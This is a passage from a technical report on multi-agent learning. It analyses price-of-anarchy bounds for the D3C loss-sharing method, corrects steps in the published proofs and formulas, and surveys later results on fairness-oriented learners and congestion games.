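The logarithmic term is the relative growth rate of agent $i$'s mixed loss while all the agents move. The squared slope comes from the smoothness inequality, which involves the loss each agent would incur by undoing its own step. The user sets the constant $\bar\mu$ as a limit on $1-\mu$, and the squared-slope term disappears as $\bar\mu$ grows.

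For example, suppose two agents each choose a number, and their losses are

$$f_1 = x_1^2 + (x_2 - 1)^2, \qquad f_2 = x_2^2 + (x_1 - 1)^2.$$

Each agent wants its own number to be 0 and the other's to be 1, so this is a continuous prisoner's dilemma. If both numbers are 0.25, each loss is 0.625. A selfish gradient step with step size 0.1 lowers both numbers to 0.2 and raises both losses to 0.68, so the local price is about 1.09. The bound with a very large $\bar\mu$ is 1.08, and the difference is a second-order error. If the agents share their losses equally, a gradient step with the same step size raises both numbers to 0.3 and lowers both losses to 0.58, so the local price is 1.

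The expression for agent $i$ depends only on that agent's mixed loss, so each agent can make its own estimate and adjust its own shares to lower it. Under the resulting rule, an agent keeps its shares if its loss is falling and changes them if its loss is rising. Gemp and colleagues relate this rule to "win-stay, lose-shift", a strategy that does well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

In many learning problems, an agent cannot work out how its shares affect the others' behaviour, so it tries a random change to its shares for a number of training steps. If its loss rises, it shifts its shares in the opposite direction. The agents only have to broadcast their rewards to one another.

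The experiments use a simplified version of the bound that drops the logarithm, so that losses can be negative, and replaces the squared-slope term with a constant. The agents therefore follow a rule inspired by the local price but do not lower the bound itself.

### Why the egalitarian estimate needs everybody

For the maximum cost, Gemp and colleagues bound the local price by

$$1 + \Delta t \left[ \frac{d}{dt}\log \max_i f_i^A(x) + \frac{\sum_i \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f_i^A(x)\rVert^2}{\bar\mu\, \max_i f_i^A(x)} \right]_+ .$$

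The logarithmic term now tracks the largest loss in the group, and the bound combines the squared slopes of all the agents. An agent can't tell from its own loss whether it is the worst off, and it doesn't know the others' slopes. The agents could broadcast their losses and slopes too, but the bound still wouldn't split into separate estimates that each agent could lower by itself. The analysis of this bound in the rest of this section is original to this report.

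Suppose three agents' losses change in one step from 10, 1 and 1 to 9.9, 1.02 and 1. The total and the maximum both fall. With a large $\bar\mu$, the egalitarian bound is 1, but the utilitarian bound is 1.02 because the second agent's loss rose by 2%. In this limit, the egalitarian bound never exceeds the utilitarian one. The egalitarian bound divides the new loss of the agent who is worst off after the step by the old maximum, which is at least that agent's own old loss. So if no agent's mixed loss rises, the local egalitarian price is 1 as well.

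These are mixed losses, and mixing preserves the total loss but can change the maximum. In Game A, two players can each pass a cost of 1 to player 1. If all three share their losses equally, each player's mixed loss is 1 in every outcome, so the egalitarian price of the mixed game is 1. Yet the outcome where player 1's original loss is 3 is still an equilibrium. To help the worst-off agent, the group would have to measure the largest original loss.

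### What the egalitarian inequality can prove

The egalitarian bound starts from the version of smoothness mentioned earlier, with a sum on the left and maxima on the right. For all outcomes $x$ and $x'$,

$$\sum_i f_i(x_i, x'_{-i}) \le \lambda \max_i f_i(x) + \mu \max_i f_i(x').$$

If $x'$ is an equilibrium and $x$ has the lowest possible maximum, then

$$\max_i f_i(x') \le \sum_i f_i(x') \le \sum_i f_i(x_i, x'_{-i}) \le \lambda \max_i f_i(x) + \mu \max_i f_i(x').$$

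Rearranging shows that the egalitarian price is at most $\lambda/(1-\mu)$.

Replacing the maximum with a sum weakens the bound. It kept the bound at $m$ or above in the game with $m$ unit jobs, and the same happens in any game with an outcome in which all $n$ agents have the same positive loss $\ell$. Using this outcome for both $x$ and $x'$ gives $n\ell \le (\lambda + \mu)\ell$, so $\lambda + \mu \ge n$, and the bound is at least $n$ for $0 \le \mu < 1$. In Gemp and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma with ten agents, for example, the egalitarian price is only 10/9, but the inequality can't give a bound below 10 unless $\mu$ is negative. The ordinary inequality for total cost requires only $\lambda + \mu \ge 1$ when the same outcome is used twice.

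A negative $\mu$ avoids the limit of $n$ but creates another problem. If the maximum loss in some outcome is $M$ times the optimum, the right-hand side must still be nonnegative there, so $\lambda \ge |\mu| M$. The bound is then at least $M|\mu|/(1+|\mu|)$, which is useful only if even the worst outcome is not much worse than the best. Within one small learning step, all outcomes are nearly equally good, so a very negative $\mu$ does no harm and the local bound can work even though the global one can't.

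### Checking the local proof

The proof of the local egalitarian bound has a gap. Write $b$ and $c$ for the largest loss before and after the step, and $a$ for the total extra loss if each agent in turn undid its own step. The egalitarian inequality then requires

$$\lambda b \ge a + (1-\mu)\,c + \Big(\sum_i f_i(x') - c\Big).$$

Gemp and colleagues replace the sum of the losses after the step with the largest of them, which removes the last bracket. The losses are positive, so their sum is at least their maximum, and the shorter condition is necessary for smoothness but not sufficient. Constants that satisfy it may violate the full inequality, so their ratio might not bound the price.

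Restoring the bracket can add as much as about $(n-1)/\bar\mu$ to the bound. This term vanishes as $\bar\mu$ grows, but it has no factor $\Delta t$, so it can be larger than everything else. With ten agents, equal losses and $\bar\mu = 100$, it is about 0.09, while a step of size 0.01 typically changes the other terms by around 0.01.

The bound is still correct. If the step is small, each agent lowers its own loss by completing its part of the step, whatever the others do, so the only equilibrium on the path is its end. The lowest maximum loss on the path is at one of its two ends, up to errors of order $\Delta t^2$. The local egalitarian price is therefore the larger of 1 and $c/b$. This is the formula without the squared slopes, and an upper bound stays valid when a nonnegative term is added.

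### What D3C achieved in experiments

All the main experiments use the utilitarian objective. In the three games below, the players' losses are equal to one another's at both the selfish equilibrium and the optimum, so the two prices are equal.

| Game | Agents | Price at the selfish equilibrium | Ratio to the optimum with D3C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 2 | Converges to 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 1.11 | Converges to 1 |
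| Braess's network | 4 | 1.23 | Near 1 on average |

The prisoner's dilemma results come from 1,000 runs with random starting strategies. In the traffic game, four drivers need 65 minutes each without the extra road and 80 with it. Ordinary learners converge to 80 minutes, while D3C agents come close to 65 on average. D3C agents also have shorter average commutes than ordinary learners on 1,000 randomly generated networks that exhibit Braess's paradox.

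The paper also reports a price of 10 for a prisoner's dilemma with ten agents, but this appears to be an error. Let $k$ be the number that each agent wants the others to choose when dealing with it, which was 1 in the two-agent example. The total loss is $n(n-1)k^2$ at the equilibrium and $(n-1)^2k^2$ at the optimum, so the price is $n/(n-1)$ for every $k$. The paper's formula, $n/(k(n-1))$, is correct only when $k = 1$.

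Gemp and colleagues prove that D3C agents do better than selfish agents in the same group. With five of each and $k = 1$, their formulas give a loss of 8.2 for each D3C agent and 9.8 for each selfish one, compared with 9 for every agent if all ten are selfish. The total loss is 90 in both cases, but the maximum loss rises from 9 to 9.8. With only three D3C agents, the total also rises, to 92.7, so partial adoption can make the group worse off on both measures.

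In three further games, agents learn by trial and error from rewards (reinforcement learning). In one of them, Coins, two agents collect coins on a grid. Taking any coin earns 1 point, but taking the other agent's coin also subtracts 2 from that agent's score. The total score of D3C agents approached that of fully cooperative agents.

In Cleanup, five agents earn rewards by eating apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a river. When the agents trained directly on the total reward, three always ate and two always cleaned. D3C agents took turns, and all of them earned something. This is better for the worst-off agent, even though D3C does not aim for it.

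D3C can also increase the worst-off agent's loss. In a small game built to test fairness, the losses are $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2 - 1.1x_1^2$. Selfish agents settle at a loss of 0 each, which is the lowest possible maximum loss. D3C agents end up with losses of 1.079 and −1.162, so the total falls by 0.083 but the maximum rises to 1.079. Gemp and colleagues present this as a moderate outcome, because minimizing the total would push the first agent's loss to infinity.

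Local estimates also miss better outcomes that are far away. In one two-agent game, even agents that already share everything equally settle in the worse of two local optima three times out of seven.

### Successors to D3C

Later work relaxes some of these requirements. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies how agents can cooperate without observing one another's rewards, and *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) studies punishment as a way to get agents to cooperate. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (2024), a planner adjusts payments while the agents learn. If the social cost has a unique minimum, the process can settle only where the equilibrium minimizes that cost.

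Another approach keeps the global price but weights each equilibrium by how often learning leads to it. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) shows that this average can still be unbounded and that, like the ordinary price, it changes when we add a constant to the costs.

### Learners judged by the total and by the worst-off

Several recent studies train agents on a fairness objective and also measure total reward. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026), seven agents played Cleanup. When they maximized total reward, they collected about 40 apples per episode. Only two agents learned to harvest, and the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for equal shares and close to 1 when one agent gets everything, was near 0.8. When they instead maximized the sum of the logarithms of their rewards, which is equivalent to maximizing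 Nash welfare, they collected about 120 apples and shared them fairly evenly.

Agents that aimed for the highest total reward reached at most a third of what was possible. No outcome has a higher total reward than the utilitarian optimum, so the shortfall is a failure of learning. Xu and colleagues think this happens because an agent that receives everybody's rewards gets little information about its own actions. They tested only one environment and have no proof that their algorithms converge.

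Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, give each agent two goals, its own return and the group's average. If improving one would harm the other, their FCGrad method improves whichever is currently lower, in a direction that leaves the other unchanged. They report mean, geometric-mean and minimum returns, and also these Gini coefficients:

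| Training method | Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group average only | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Own return only | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Penalty for inequality | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

In Cleanup, FCGrad had about the same mean return as training on the group average and the highest minimum return. In Harvest, where agents must avoid picking apples faster than they regrow, agents penalized for inequality had the most equal returns but performed poorly, so a low Gini coefficient doesn't mean the worst-off agent is doing well.

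Rewarding agents directly for the group's minimum reward has been less successful. In *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), each agent's reward combined its own with the lowest in the group. The agents ended up much like selfish ones. Their total reward was the lowest of the methods compared, but it was better balanced among them.

*Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (2026) tested agents that can pass messages in a seven-agent game, with both a sum and a sum of logarithms as targets. In the runs that maximized welfare without requiring an equilibrium, the agents came close to the target.

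*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios built around two-player games. In 90% of scenarios, the outcomes with the highest total payoff were also those with the highest minimum payoff. All the exceptions were in Chicken, where each player wants the other to back down. Because the games are symmetric, a best outcome often treats both players equally, and the choice of measure then matters little. Results varied far more between models than between measures. In prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the action with the best total 98% of the time, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2% of the time.

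How fast agents learn can also determine who loses. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, simulated two groups of 100 commuters in a simplified Amsterdam metro. They computed the equilibrium before the North–South line opened, with that line, and with a hypothetical further link.

| Network | Utilitarian price | Average cost, worse-off group | Average cost, other group |
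|---|---|---|---|
| Before the North–South line | 1 | 62 | 35 |
| With the line | 1 | 44 | 30 |
| With the further link | 1 | 36 | 31 |

The group averages can be calculated from the total costs and gaps the study reports. The utilitarian price stays at 1 even though the gap between the groups shrinks from 27 to about 5.

When the commuters learned by trial and error, Michailidis and colleagues measured the price of learning, which is the current total cost divided by the lowest possible total. With the North–South line in place, the price of learning always returned to 1. But if the eastern group learned faster, the western group ended up with longer travel times than at the equilibrium. With the further link, unequal learning speeds sometimes kept the price of learning above 1 permanently.
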